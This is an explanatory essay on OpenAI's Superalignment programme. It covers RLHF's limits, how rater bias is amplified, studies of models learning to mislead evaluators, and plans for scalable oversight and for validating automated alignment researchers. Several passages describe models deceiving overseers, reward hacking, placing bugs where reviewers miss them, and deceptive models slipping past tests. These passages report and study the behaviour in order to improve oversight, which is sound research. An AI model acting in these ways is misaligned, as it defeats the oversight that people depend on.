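# OpenAI's four-year target for aligning superintelligence, read as an estimate of difficulty

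## What did OpenAI promise in July 2023?

Superalignment was a research programme at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. OpenAI announced it on 5 July 2023 and set a target of working out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than any human. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and then chief scientist, led the programme with Jan Leike, the head of alignment. Both men resigned in May 2024 and OpenAI dissolved the team, about ten months after announcing it. The original deadline, the middle of 2027, has still not arrived.

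The programme's founding text is OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), a short web post by Leike and Sutskever. Much of the later argument over whether the target was sensible depends on exactly what they committed the company to, and some of that is in the post's three footnotes.

### The vocabulary

Alignment means making an AI system act as its developers or users intend. In the announcement, OpenAI asked how humans can ensure that AI systems much smarter than them "follow human intent." This goal is narrower than making AI good for the world, because a system could follow its users' intent perfectly and still do harm if its users want to cause harm.

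OpenAI's purpose is to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), which its 2018 charter defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, points out that there are other definitions, but most of them set the bar roughly at human ability across a wide range of mental tasks.

OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), posted six weeks before the announcement, described superintelligence as "dramatically more capable than even AGI". The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, explained the difference to lay readers in its newsletter that July. Humans count as generally intelligent because they can learn a wide range of skills, such as driving, taking a derivative or playing the piano. A superintelligence would have the breadth of general intelligence but be far more intelligent than people,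 perhaps as far above humanity as humanity is above chimpanzees, a comparison the newsletter called conservative. "Superalignment" therefore means aligning superintelligence, not doing alignment exceptionally well.

The standard alignment method in 2023 was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to give the kind people prefer.

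### The claims

Taken apart, the announcement comes to six claims.

1. Superintelligence seems far off but "could arrive this decade", and it could lead to the disempowerment of humanity or to human extinction.
2. OpenAI has no method for steering or controlling such a system, or for preventing it from "going rogue".
3. Current alignment techniques rely on humans supervising AI. Humans will not be able to supervise systems much smarter than themselves reliably, so those techniques "will not scale to superintelligence".
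4. The problem therefore needs new scientific and technical breakthroughs.
5. OpenAI's goal is to solve "the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment" in four years.
6. OpenAI will dedicate to the problem, over those four years, 20% of the computing power it has secured to date.

The remark about this decade is a weak forecast, since "could" gives no probability. In May the company had called it conceivable that AI would exceed expert skill in most domains within ten years, which is just as loose. The statement about existing techniques is much firmer. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who was otherwise deeply sceptical of the plan, gave OpenAI high marks in *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce* (2023) for writing that current solutions will not scale, rather than that they may not.

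OpenAI's goal was to solve alignment by July 2027, but it did not predict that this would happen. It called the goal "incredibly ambitious" and added that "we're not guaranteed to succeed". Leike repeated the caveat on Twitter the same day but said he was optimistic. The pledge of computing power was the only item on the list that OpenAI could carry out simply by deciding to, without needing a breakthrough.

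OpenAI did not list the "core technical challenges". Three weeks later, Daniel Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI risk research, asked Leike what they were. The transcript, Filan (2023), *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, is the best explanation of the announcement from someone who wrote it. Leike answered that he meant the general technical measures for aligning a superintelligence with a set of human values. The team planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a human expert, then use it to work on aligning superintelligence. Filan asked whether building that system would be enough to meet the target. Leike said it would not, because the system was only a means and the four years covered the alignment of superintelligence itself. If the team missed the target, he said, "we have to tell the public that we haven't achieved our goal".

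### The footnotes

OpenAI explained in a footnote that it wrote "superintelligence" rather than "AGI" to stress a much higher level of capability. It was very unsure how fast the technology would develop over the next few years, so it chose to aim at "the more difficult target". The reasoning seems to be that if progress was quick, a method good enough for human-level systems might go out of date soon after it was ready. A laboratory that showed in 2027 that its human-level systems were well aligned would therefore have done something valuable but still fallen short of OpenAI's stated target.

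In the main text, OpenAI gave one reason existing methods would fail, which is that humans will no longer be able to judge what the AI is doing. In another footnote, it added that other assumptions could also break down, and named two. The first is favourable generalization, meaning that a model that behaved well in training will go on behaving well in situations that training never covered. This was already failing in small ways. Leike told Filan that ChatGPT, though trained to refuse help with crimes, would often give the help anyway if a user asked it to play a role. The second assumption is that models cannot detect and undermine their own supervision during training. RLHF had been applied to models too weak to work out how their trainers were checking them and exploit the gaps, but a much smarter model might manage it. So even a perfect answer to the supervision problem might leave superintelligence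 unaligned. Mowshowitz thought the note useful but too mild, and would have written that these assumptions will fail.

In the remaining footnote, OpenAI said that "solving" the problem requires evidence and arguments good enough to "convince the machine learning and safety community". If the company did not reach very high confidence in its solutions, it hoped that its findings would at least let everyone plan accordingly.

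Under this condition, a method that worked but that outsiders had no good reason to trust would not count. Leike defended the condition to Filan by saying that people easily convince themselves of whatever they have an incentive to believe. He said the team's main responsibility was therefore to convince the scientific or safety community that a system was safe to run, which required independent assessment as well as the team's own evidence. Audits in particular, he said, should come from outside because his team was part of OpenAI.

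The condition is also vague, because OpenAI did not say who belongs to the community, how much of it has to agree, or what evidence would be enough. In the same interview, Leike said that experts disagreed a lot about how hard alignment is, and people who disagree about how hard a problem is will probably disagree about whether someone has solved it. The Center for AI Safety raised the more basic doubt that alignment may not be a problem anyone can solve once and for all. It may need a variety of measures and continued vigilance, in which case the work would never be finished.

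### What the target left out

OpenAI said the new team's work was in addition to its existing work on the safety of current models and on other risks, including misuse, economic disruption, disinformation, bias and discrimination, and addiction and overreliance. The four-year target did not cover these risks. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Leike that summer for the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice charity, asked what would happen to the existing safety work. Leike said that fixing jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into doing what its developers trained it to refuse), monitoring for abuse and similar work would continue alongside the ChatGPT product. His own team would work on "alignment problems that we don't really have yet".

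The question of whose values a superintelligence should follow was also out of scope. OpenAI wrote only one sentence in the announcement about "related sociotechnical problems", on which it was consulting experts from other disciplines. In its May post on governance, the company had written more specifically that people around the world should democratically decide the bounds and defaults for AI systems, and that it did not yet know how to design a mechanism for that. When Filan asked Leike what research other groups could usefully do, Leike first mentioned a fair and legitimate process for eliciting values from society.

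This makes the target narrower than it sounds. OpenAI could have met it in full without settling whose intent the system should follow or what to do when people's intents conflict. OpenAI said in the announcement that managing superintelligence would also require new institutions for governance.

### The team and the computing power

Leike told Filan in July 2023 that the team had about 20 people and might have 30 by the end of the year. He thought it unlikely to pass a hundred within the four years. He expected the growth to come from AI systems doing the research.

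Most of these people had worked on alignment before. According to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023), Leike said that most of OpenAI's previous alignment team had joined. Half of that earlier team, "practical alignment", worked on the company's most capable current models, especially GPT-4, and the other half, "scalable alignment", worked on problems expected later. After ChatGPT became a large product, the practical work spread to other teams, and Leike estimated that more than a hundred people, perhaps hundreds, were doing it. The scalable half became Superalignment. OpenAI therefore had several times more people working on the behavior of its current models than on aligning superintelligence, the problem it had just linked to human extinction.

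The computing power was meant to make up for that. "Compute" here mostly means time on the specialised chips that train and run AI models. Leike told both interviewers that "secured to date" covered everything OpenAI had access to in July 2023, plus everything it had placed purchase orders for. He told Filan that the figure was 20% because it had to be large enough to show that the company was serious, but that people could have asked whether OpenAI could still train state-of-the-art models if it had been much larger. On Twitter he called it the largest investment in alignment ever made, and said it was probably more than humanity had spent on alignment research up to then.

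OpenAI promised a fifth of the compute it owned or had ordered on a particular date. The pledge sounded larger when the Center for AI Safety described the team as having 20% of OpenAI's compute, and when Wiblin, introducing his interview, spoke of over 20% of the company's computational resources. Mowshowitz noted that the pledge was not a fifth of future compute, because the total was bound to grow. If it grew tenfold by 2027, a fifth of the 2023 stock would be 2% of the whole. Mowshowitz still thought the amount was far beyond anyone's expectations. Leike told Wiblin that the compute was for the problem, not just the team, and that another group, better at running methods at large scale, might end up spending much of it. He did not promise that the share would keep pace as OpenAI bought more, but he thought the team could get more if it ran out and had a good plan for using it.

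Even the rate of spending was undefined. In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI*, Kahn (2024) quoted a person familiar with the team's work who said that nobody told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each, or 1% or 2% a year for three years with the bulk in the fourth. Kahn's sources said the company fell well short on any of these readings. About 25 people remained on the team when OpenAI disbanded it.

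### Unsolved, and tractable

The announcement makes the problem sound harder in one place than in another. OpenAI wrote that it had no solution, that existing techniques would fail and that breakthroughs were needed. Further down, in a passage inviting machine learning researchers to apply for jobs, it wrote, "We believe this is a tractable machine learning problem".

Some of that optimism was for recruitment. The company wanted people who had succeeded elsewhere in machine learning and had never worked on alignment, and few of them would change fields for a problem they thought hopeless. But OpenAI also gave reasons for its optimism in the body of the text, saying that many ideas had shown promise in preliminary experiments, that there were increasingly useful metrics for progress, and that researchers could study many of the problems on existing models. Leike likewise told Wiblin that he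 had no answer to how one aligns a system vastly smarter than humans and did not think anyone had, but he told Filan that the alignment problem felt "very tractable".

A problem can be unsolved and still be tractable, in the sense that people can run experiments on it and see whether they are making progress. This seems to be roughly what Leike meant, since he called the problem tractable because there were good ideas to try rigorously and measure. But being able to make progress on a problem tells you little about how much progress it needs. OpenAI's reasons for optimism support the claim that useful work could begin in 2023, but they give much less support to a finishing date, particularly for work that depends on breakthroughs nobody has made yet. Mowshowitz also disputed the description of alignment as a machine learning problem. He agreed that the field needed more machine learning talent,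 but thought alignment was a multidisciplinary problem that people happen to work on largely through machine learning.

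## Why would human feedback not be enough for superintelligence?

OpenAI wrote that its alignment techniques "will not scale to superintelligence", and RLHF was the only technique it named. Whether OpenAI was right depends on what RLHF requires of human raters. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described how OpenAI used RLHF to make InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. Leike was one of the two team leads.

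### How RLHF works

Ouyang and colleagues started from GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI language model, and hired 40 contractors. The work had three steps.

1. The contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This step used about 13,000 prompts.
2. The contractors ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt, for about 33,000 prompts. OpenAI used the rankings to train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer the contractors would prefer.
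3. The language model answered about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model towards higher scores.

In the third step, the reward model scored the language model's outputs in place of the contractors, so the language model trained on whatever the reward model had learned from them, including mistakes. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the procedure aligned GPT-3 to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and researchers, and not to broader human values.

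A reward model has to give each answer a score, but people supply only comparisons. Developers usually get from one to the other with the Bradley-Terry model, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets out. Each answer has a hidden strength $p$, and a judge prefers answer 1 to answer 2 with probability $p_1/(p_1+p_2)$. Writing each strength as $e^{r}$, where $r$ is the score, gives

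$$P(\text{answer 1 preferred}) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}} = \sigma(r_1 - r_2), \qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Only the gap between the two scores matters. A gap of zero means that the judge is equally likely to pick either answer. To train the reward model, developers minimise the loss

$$L = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{preferred}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

averaged over all the comparisons. The loss is large when the reward model gives the rejected answer the higher score. At the minimum, the gaps between scores reproduce how often people preferred one answer to the other.

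In the third step, the developers look for the language model $\pi$ that maximises

$$\text{average reward} - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the language model before this step. The KL divergence measures how far the new model's distribution of answers has moved from that of $\pi_0$. Developers include this penalty because the reward model is reliable only for answers like those the raters saw. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, and a small $\beta$ lets the model move far from $\pi_0$ to increase reward.

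### What a slight bias in the raters does

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out what this procedure does to a bias in the ratings. It starts from the exact solution to the trade-off between reward and penalty, where an answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times $e^{r/\beta}$.

Suppose that a question has two likely answers, a polished one that is wrong and a plain one that is right, and that raters prefer the polished one 60% of the time. To match that rate, the reward model has to score the polished answer higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.405. Let the language model begin at even odds between the two answers, and let $\beta$ be 0.1. After training, the odds are

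$$\frac{\pi(\text{wrong})}{\pi(\text{right})} = 1 \times e^{0.405/0.1} = 1.5^{10} \approx 58$$

The raters picked the wrong answer 60% of the time, but the model now gives it more than 98% of the time.

If 60% of raters instead preferred the right answer, the same calculation would have the model favour it by 58 to 1, making the model far more reliable than any one rater. If the raters split evenly, the gap would be zero and training would leave the odds unchanged. Careless mistakes mostly cancel out across many raters, but RLHF amplifies any leaning that most raters share, whether towards the right answer or the wrong one.

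In practice $\beta$ can be smaller still. *RLBFF* (2025), a paper on combining human feedback with automatically checkable rewards, reports better results with a coefficient of 0.01 than with 0.05. In the formula, 0.01 would give odds of about 4 × 10¹⁷ to 1. That number shouldn't be taken literally, because the formula describes an ideal optimum that real training runs only approximate, and the scale of rewards varies between reward models. Still, the penalty offers little protection against a consistent bias.

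The size of the shift also depends on the starting model. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a model that gave the wrong answer once in a thousand tries before training would give it about once in 18 afterwards. Shapira and colleagues show that the shift nearly vanishes when the starting model already assigns high probability to the right answer, whatever the user believes. They also show that, under heavy optimisation, a few rare answers with very high scores can determine the outcome, even if wrong answers score worse on average.

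### Humans do not improve as AI does

The argument so far is about biased raters, who already exist. The further claim about superintelligence is that the bias will get worse and nobody will be able to see it.

RLHF can go wrong when the reward model predicts raters' judgments poorly. The language model then learns to give answers that score well but that any person would reject. Developers can notice this and collect more comparisons. The problem is harder to fix when the reward model accurately predicts the raters' judgments, including their mistakes, because more comparisons from the same people will contain the same mistakes.

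Leike expected the harder case because, as he told Wiblin, "humans don't scale with AI progress". As AI systems improve, they do more complicated work, but the people checking it do not become more capable. In 2023 he thought raters could mostly tell which of two responses was better, because ChatGPT's tasks were not very complex. He also told Filan that if AI systems did the work of millions of researchers, there would be too much for people to examine in detail, and they would miss important bugs.

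Leike also pointed out that developers want a model to learn "I shouldn't make mistakes", while RLHF trains it to avoid the mistakes that humans would find. Both lessons lead to the same behavior if raters catch every error. When they miss one, the wrong answer gets a good score, and if the error makes the answer more attractive, the training data favors learning to avoid only the mistakes humans would find. Leike gave the example of a model that has had years of feedback on its code. That feedback has, in effect, shown it in detail which bugs people spot and which they miss, so it could place a security hole where nobody would look.

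Wiblin described to Leike a case in which trainers catch a model's lie nine times out of ten and accidentally reward it the tenth time. Some people expect the model to acquire a general aversion to lying, as most humans do, while others expect it to become a very sophisticated liar. Leike answered that nobody knew which would happen and that researchers should find out by experiment. His argument therefore shows that imperfect ratings leave room for a model to learn concealment, but not how often models would learn it.

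### A weak claim and a strong one

People who say that RLHF will not scale may mean that unaided human rating stops working once tasks are hard enough, or they may be making the stronger claim that RLHF-style methods as a whole fail at superintelligence.

The weak claim is very plausible, and the arithmetic above shows how the failure would happen. The strong claim does not follow, because the formulas do not require the comparisons to come from an unaided person. Leike suggested to Wiblin that developers could use RLHF to train an assistant to find bugs, which is an easier task to supervise, and then let people use the assistant when they judge code. He described such methods, known as scalable oversight, as a natural continuation of RLHF. If they worked, developers could keep the reward model and the policy training and replace the contractor with a better judge. A model might also apply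 what it learned from tasks people can judge to tasks they cannot, a possibility the team planned to study.

The strong claim requires another premise. One candidate is that no form of assistance will keep the judge's errors small enough. Another is the worry in OpenAI's footnote about generalization and undermined supervision, which even a perfect rater would not remove. Leike told Wiblin that a system that truly wants to help and one that only pretends to will "look exactly the same when we're looking".

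OpenAI wrote that its "current" techniques would fail because they rely on human supervision. This is the weak claim applied to a very hard case. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former member of the team, made the same argument in the *Superalignment* chapter of Situational Awareness. He wrote that RLHF works very well on current systems, but that people supervising superhuman ones would be like first graders supervising people with several doctorates. The comparison is a good one for unaided humans, but it leaves open how well people could supervise with good tools.

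### Experiments on misled raters

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) made the best-known attempt to detect RLHF teaching a model to mislead people, in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They chose two tasks with reliable answer keys so that they could compare what people approved with what was correct. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and argued for its choice. In the programming task, a model wrote code to solve a problem. Both models were small, with about seven billion parameters each.

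For the reading task, the researchers recruited 35 people through Upwork, a freelancing site, and gave them the passage and three minutes per question. For the programming task, they recruited ten students, who had ten minutes and could write and run their own tests. The evaluators did not know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF. In all three set-ups, approval rose after RLHF while correctness barely changed.

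| Task and training reward | Rise in human approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model built for the task | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, passing the two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

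After RLHF, the reading model gave more consistent arguments for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and that passed the evaluators' tests but failed the full set. When Wen and colleagues trained the models on true correctness instead, they became more accurate and misled people far less, which suggests that the flawed reward was the cause.

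The experiment had serious faults. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll set out to build on it and reported in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the training code cut the passages very short. In 86 to 88% of examples, the remaining text did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model received no passage at all. The original paper's first author told them this was because human judges in earlier work had also lacked access to the full story, though those judges had other aids. On questions with two options, the original model's accuracy started at about 52% and ended at about 50%. The model had almost no way to learn to answer correctly, so it could gain reward only by making its answers sound convincing.

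Chandna and colleagues then supplied the full passages, switched to a newer model that could read them, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking (raising the score in ways the designers did not intend) disappeared. When they kept the newer model but restored the cuts, accuracy stayed near chance and the reward hacking did not return, so they could not say which change had removed it. They reran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human study. They also found cuts in about a third of the programming prompts. They do not dispute that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and they say this has already happened in products trained on user feedback.

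The study by Wen and colleagues shows that a judge with no means of checking will reward persuasion, and that real people may then believe the result. It is poor evidence of how often this happens in a normal RLHF pipeline. The repaired run is just as important, because the same kind of training made the model much more accurate once the judge could see the passage. This evidence suggests that the quality of the judge matters more than the algorithm, as we would expect if the weak claim is true.

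A smaller study, *The Compliance Gap* (2026), tested whether people can judge how an AI system did its work. Ten volunteers read 29 matched pairs of sessions and tried to tell, from the text alone, whether the system had followed instructions about process or had only claimed to. They agreed with each other only slightly, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.130, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. By majority vote, they identified none of the 15 responses that did comply. The task was deliberately difficult and the sample tiny, so the figures are weak evidence about ordinary rating. Still, the text did not give these volunteers enough information to judge compliance, even though nothing in the study was superhuman.

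The evidence is broader for sycophancy, a model's tendency to affirm what the user already believes even when it is false. Shapira and colleagues measured several reward models on several datasets and found that they often scored agreement with a false belief higher than correction of it. These gaps shifted behavior in every configuration they tried. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) goes further and argues that no amount of preference data can remove the problem, because agreement looks like quality to the rater and a simple comparison cannot separate the two. That seems too strong, since Shapira and colleagues derive a penalty on agreement that stops training from increasing sycophancy while changing the result as little as possible. But somebody must already have noticed the bias and be able to measure it before they can write such a penalty, which rules it out for errors that no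 human would find.

### The success of RLHF as evidence the other way

Leike told Filan that when he began working on RLHF, he thought there was a reasonable chance that it would not work on any useful timescale. RLHF combined deep reinforcement learning with training one network against another, and both were unreliable at the time. It then worked on Atari games and, more strikingly, on language models. Leike concluded that alignment "is easier than I thought", and reasoned that he would have had to conclude the opposite if RLHF had failed.

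Training with human feedback produced large improvements in InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues found that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. People preferred the full-size InstructGPT to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, the InstructGPT models made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. They also followed instructions in other languages, although nearly all their training data was in English.

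The preference results are the least surprising, as Leike remarked to Wiblin, since a model trained on human preferences will do better on them. The drop in invented facts is better evidence, because it concerns something other than whether people liked the answer. The transfer across languages matters most for superintelligence, because the model behaved well on inputs that the raters had hardly covered. Even so, people could judge all of these tasks. The results show that RLHF works when most raters are right, while the prediction for superintelligence is about what happens when they are not. Leike seems to have agreed, because in the same answer he said that he did not think RLHF was the solution to alignment, especially for superintelligence.

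### What laboratories have added since

Developers now supplement or sometimes replace human ratings with several other sources of reward. One is feedback from AI systems. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) describes reward models that write a critique of an answer and then use it to score the answer. The method worked when the developers started from a model trained to reason, but not from an ordinary language model.

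Written specifications can replace some human feedback. Researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, introduced one such method, Constitutional AI, in 2022. People write a list of principles and a model judges answers against it, so people no longer have to rate every answer for harmfulness.

Developers can also do without a judge when a task has a definite right answer. For example, they can run tests on a program or use software to check a formal proof.

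These additions are only weak evidence that human rating was reaching its limits, because human ratings are slow and expensive, and developers would want to replace many of them even if every rater were perfect. The substitutes also have faults. Leike (2026), in *Alignment is not solved*, recalled that Claude Sonnet 3.7, an early 2025 model trained with a lot of reinforcement learning, "loves hacking test cases". *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) reports that AI judges of safety share a blind spot, and argues for audits that do not rely on those judges. A majority vote among the judges would not correct a shared blind spot, just as it would not correct a bias shared by all raters.

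Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that alignment training for production models still relies heavily on human review. He argued that the field had not yet faced the problem of overseeing systems smarter than their overseers, since people could still understand what current models were doing by reading the transcripts. Leike, who had moved to Anthropic, agreed in January 2026 that the field was still working "on easy mode", where he said simple interventions were very effective. He reported that a mixture of example answers, training prompts and synthetic data for the reward model had reduced one kind of misbehavior, in which models acted against their operators in test scenarios, to essentially zero from Claude Sonnet 4.5 onwards.

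Models have improved since both men wrote, so the easy period may be shorter than they assumed. But when they wrote, the strong claim had not had a real test. The closest thing to one is work that can't be checked automatically and that even experts are unsure how to judge, which Leike calls "hard fuzzy tasks". His team spent much of 2025 trying to improve AI-assisted oversight of such tasks and made little progress. He did not know why. His best guess was that the fuzzy tasks the team had labels for do not benefit from step-by-step reasoning, so the methods had nothing to improve.

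## How was an AI researcher supposed to solve the problem?

Leike had been arguing for an automated alignment researcher, run in many copies, since well before OpenAI set itself a deadline.

### Origins in 2022

In March 2022, Leike posted an essay called *A minimal viable product for alignment* on his blog, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*. He thought that humans might not be able to find a complete solution unaided, but that they might manage the simpler task of building an AI system aligned well enough to speed up the search. He asked what the best of 100 alignment ideas from a future language model would look like, and then the best of a million.

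By August the idea was company policy. In OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), Leike and two colleagues described three strands of work: training models with human feedback, training models to help people evaluate other models, and training models to do alignment research. They hoped to hand almost all of the thinking that alignment research requires to models, while human researchers reviewed the results. They also wrote that OpenAI could probably build systems good enough to advance the research substantially "even without fundamentally new alignment ideas".

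Less than a year later, OpenAI said that aligning superintelligence needed breakthroughs. The two statements are consistent if AI systems make the breakthroughs. People would only have to align a system about as intelligent as themselves, and that system would handle any harder problems.

In December 2022 Leike defended the plan in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*, where he explained why he thought the smaller job was so much easier. An automated researcher would not need to be fully aligned, only aligned enough to be useful on one narrow kind of work. It could do without internet access, persistent memory or goals of its own. It could also be slower or more expensive than a less aligned system, because it would not have to compete with one in a market. (Researchers call this extra cost of an aligned system an "alignment tax".)

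One serious caveat OpenAI listed in August was that even the weakest model able to contribute to alignment research could be too dangerous to use unless people had already aligned it properly. In that case, the company would not get much help from them. Critics later used this point to argue that the plan was circular.

### Which work the team had to automate

Leike told Filan that he divided the tasks into two kinds. One was ordinary machine learning engineering, such as writing the code for an experiment, running it and looking at the results. The other was deciding what alignment research to do, from big questions such as how to make progress on interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model) to small ones such as what to try next after finishing a paper. Leike expected the AI industry to automate the engineering anyway, because making models more capable takes the same skills,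 so his team's job was to automate the decisions about research.

This division saved the team a lot of work but left it with the part that is harder to check. A researcher can usually find out whether code runs, but it may take years to learn whether a research direction is any good. Leike said that experts disagreed a lot about which directions were promising, and he had written in the December essay that choosing what to work on was probably the part he would least like to entrust to models he wasn't sure were aligned.

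Filan objected that a system can't decide what to do next without having the whole goal in mind, which didn't sound like a small, contained task. Leike answered that developers could put the broad goal in the prompt. In training, a person would judge whether a suggested direction looked better than their own ideas, without waiting for the project to finish. Developers would then chain many such tasks together. He accepted that a system trained this way might be less capable than one trained on final outcomes. The reward would also depend on whether an idea looks good to a person, which is the weakness of RLHF that the plan was supposed to overcome.

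A system that automates alignment research would also be good at making AI more capable. Leike thought alignment would still gain more, because far fewer people work on it. That would be true if automation gave both fields the same amount of extra labor, but if it made both ten times as productive, their relative sizes would not change.

### The steps

The plan first required a model capable enough to do the research. Leike left building it to others and said it would "definitely happen". OpenAI had already tried GPT-4 on alignment tasks, but he said it was not smart enough to be very useful.

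The team would then have to get the model to use its abilities on alignment research as intended. One source of training signal was scalable oversight, and OpenAI's main version of it was recursive reward modeling. Developers train an assistant to help people evaluate a task, which should be easier than doing the task. A person working with the assistant can then supervise a new model on a harder task. That model can provide better assistants, and the process repeats.

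The other source was generalization from problems that people can judge to problems they can't. Leike had earlier warned in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* that developers who rely mainly on generalization are "flying blind" because they can't tell when it stops working. He preferred that people, with help, remain able to check any piece of work, even if they checked only a sample.

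The next step was validation, which meant telling an aligned model from one that was pretending to be aligned. Leike wanted to use tests that developers had not used in training. OpenAI also proposed automated searches for bad behavior and for suspicious structures inside the model. As an example of searching inside a model, Leike described work in which GPT-4 wrote an explanation for every neuron in GPT-2, a much smaller model. The explanations were mostly poor. He told Filan that interpretability had no "slam dunk" results on language models yet, and that it might be neither necessary nor sufficient for alignment. Still, he thought it would be crazy not to try, because researchers can measure and alter every value in an artificial network.

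Mowshowitz objected that automated searches select against only the problems they can detect. Keeping the tests out of training only partly solves this, because developers whose model fails will change something and try again. If a test catches 95% of deceptive models and every attempt produces a deceptive one, the chance that at least one passes in 20 attempts is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

The team planned to train misaligned models on purpose and see whether its tests caught them. Leike didn't want to train a model to copy itself out of OpenAI's computers, in case it succeeded. He suggested a harmless goal instead, such as getting a person to say a certain catchphrase or running a Python command that does nothing. The team could then measure how much help a model needed before it could lie consistently enough to pass the tests. Leike compared the exercise to hiring someone to break into a building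 and shake the owner's hand. Mowshowitz replied that the dangerous problems are the ones developers did not think to plant, in systems more intelligent than whatever is supervising them. The exercise is useful for showing that a test can fail, but it gives much weaker assurance that a test works.

Once the team trusted the AI researcher, they would run a very large number of copies of it. Leike spoke of systems doing "thousands of years of equivalent work within every week". Even one thousand years of work a week is the output of about 52,000 people, and his team had about 20.

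The copies would first align the next, somewhat more capable version of themselves, rather than a superintelligence. That version would then do the same for its successor. Leike expected later generations to do very different research, perhaps including formal proofs that a system was safe.

### Critique models and what a model leaves out

The simplest form of scalable oversight is a critique model, which reads another model's answer and points out what is wrong with it. People can confirm a flaw much more easily than they can find it.

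By 2022 there was some evidence that AI could help people evaluate AI output. OpenAI reported that people found 50% more flaws in a model's summaries, on average, when they had the model's critiques. The critiques also helped when people had deliberately written the summaries to be plausible but wrong. Leike considered the effect surprisingly strong, because the task wasn't hard for humans and the model wasn't superhuman at it. He allowed that the labelers might simply not have been very careful.

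A critique model is much less useful if it detects problems but doesn't report them. Leike's team tried to measure this with the discriminator-critique gap. The researchers take a good answer, make a second version with a subtle flaw, and train the model to tell the two apart. The accuracy of this trained model, called the discriminator, gives an estimate of how well the model can detect flaws. The researchers then have the model write a critique of the flawed version and count how often it mentions the flaw.

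Suppose the discriminator identifies the flawed answer in 90 of 100 pairs. Guessing would be right half the time, so we would expect a score of about 90 if it recognised 80 flaws and guessed on the other 20 pairs. If the critiques mention only 60 of the flaws, the model can detect about 20 that it does not report.

Leike trusted the discriminator as a measure of knowledge because training can adjust every weight in the model, so if the knowledge is anywhere inside, training should be able to find it. In an idealised case where a single neuron out of a billion carried the information, each labeled example would rule out about half of the candidates, so 30 examples would be enough. He stressed that real models don't work like this.

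*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) measured the gap less directly. The researchers had the model write several answers to a question, then calculated the gap as the difference in quality between the answer the discriminator rated highest and the answer with the least severe critique.

Leike reported in the December essay that this gap was surprisingly small, and that the team had since struggled to find a clear example of a large gap, even on coding data made for that purpose. He took this as a sign that models were quite good at explaining the flaws in their own work to people. He was worried, though, that the gap did not shrink as models got bigger.

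The small gap is weaker evidence than it seems. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, a human checked whether each critique was valid, while the discriminator had no such help. On simple tasks the critiques even beat the discriminator. Critiques can't express more knowledge than the model has, so the human check probably hid part of any gap. The researchers also tried replacing the human with a model that predicted how helpful people would find a critique, and expected this difference to disappear in very large models.

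Even a true gap of zero would not show that the oversight works. If the discriminator gets only 55 pairs out of 100 right, it recognises about 10 flaws. Critiques that mention those 10 leave no gap, but the other 90 flaws go unnoticed. The measure only detects flaws that the model can recognise but doesn't mention.

Filan raised a different worry, that people might train a model to write convincing but empty critiques by rewarding those that sound good. The discriminator might likewise learn to spot whatever seems wrong to people. Leike called this one of the key things the team had to work out. He again proposed training a deceptive model on purpose to see whether the oversight caught it.

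He also described a preliminary experiment in which people who could not code used an AI assistant to look for bugs, but didn't know what to ask it. So assistance can extend a competent person's judgment, but it seems to do little for someone who doesn't know the subject. In really novel alignment research, everyone may be partly in that position.

### How much faster would research go?

Leike wanted to automate 99% or 99.9% of the work because the part people still do limits how fast research can go. If AI does 99% of the tasks in negligible time, the rest takes people a hundredth of the original time, so research goes 100 times faster. At 99.9%, it goes 1,000 times faster.

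This leaves out the time people spend checking what the AI did. Let $h$ be the share of the original work that people still do themselves, and $r$ the time they spend on review, also as a share of the original time. Then

$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{1}{h + r}$$

| Share automated | No review | Review takes 5% | Review takes 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10x | 6.7x | 2.5x |
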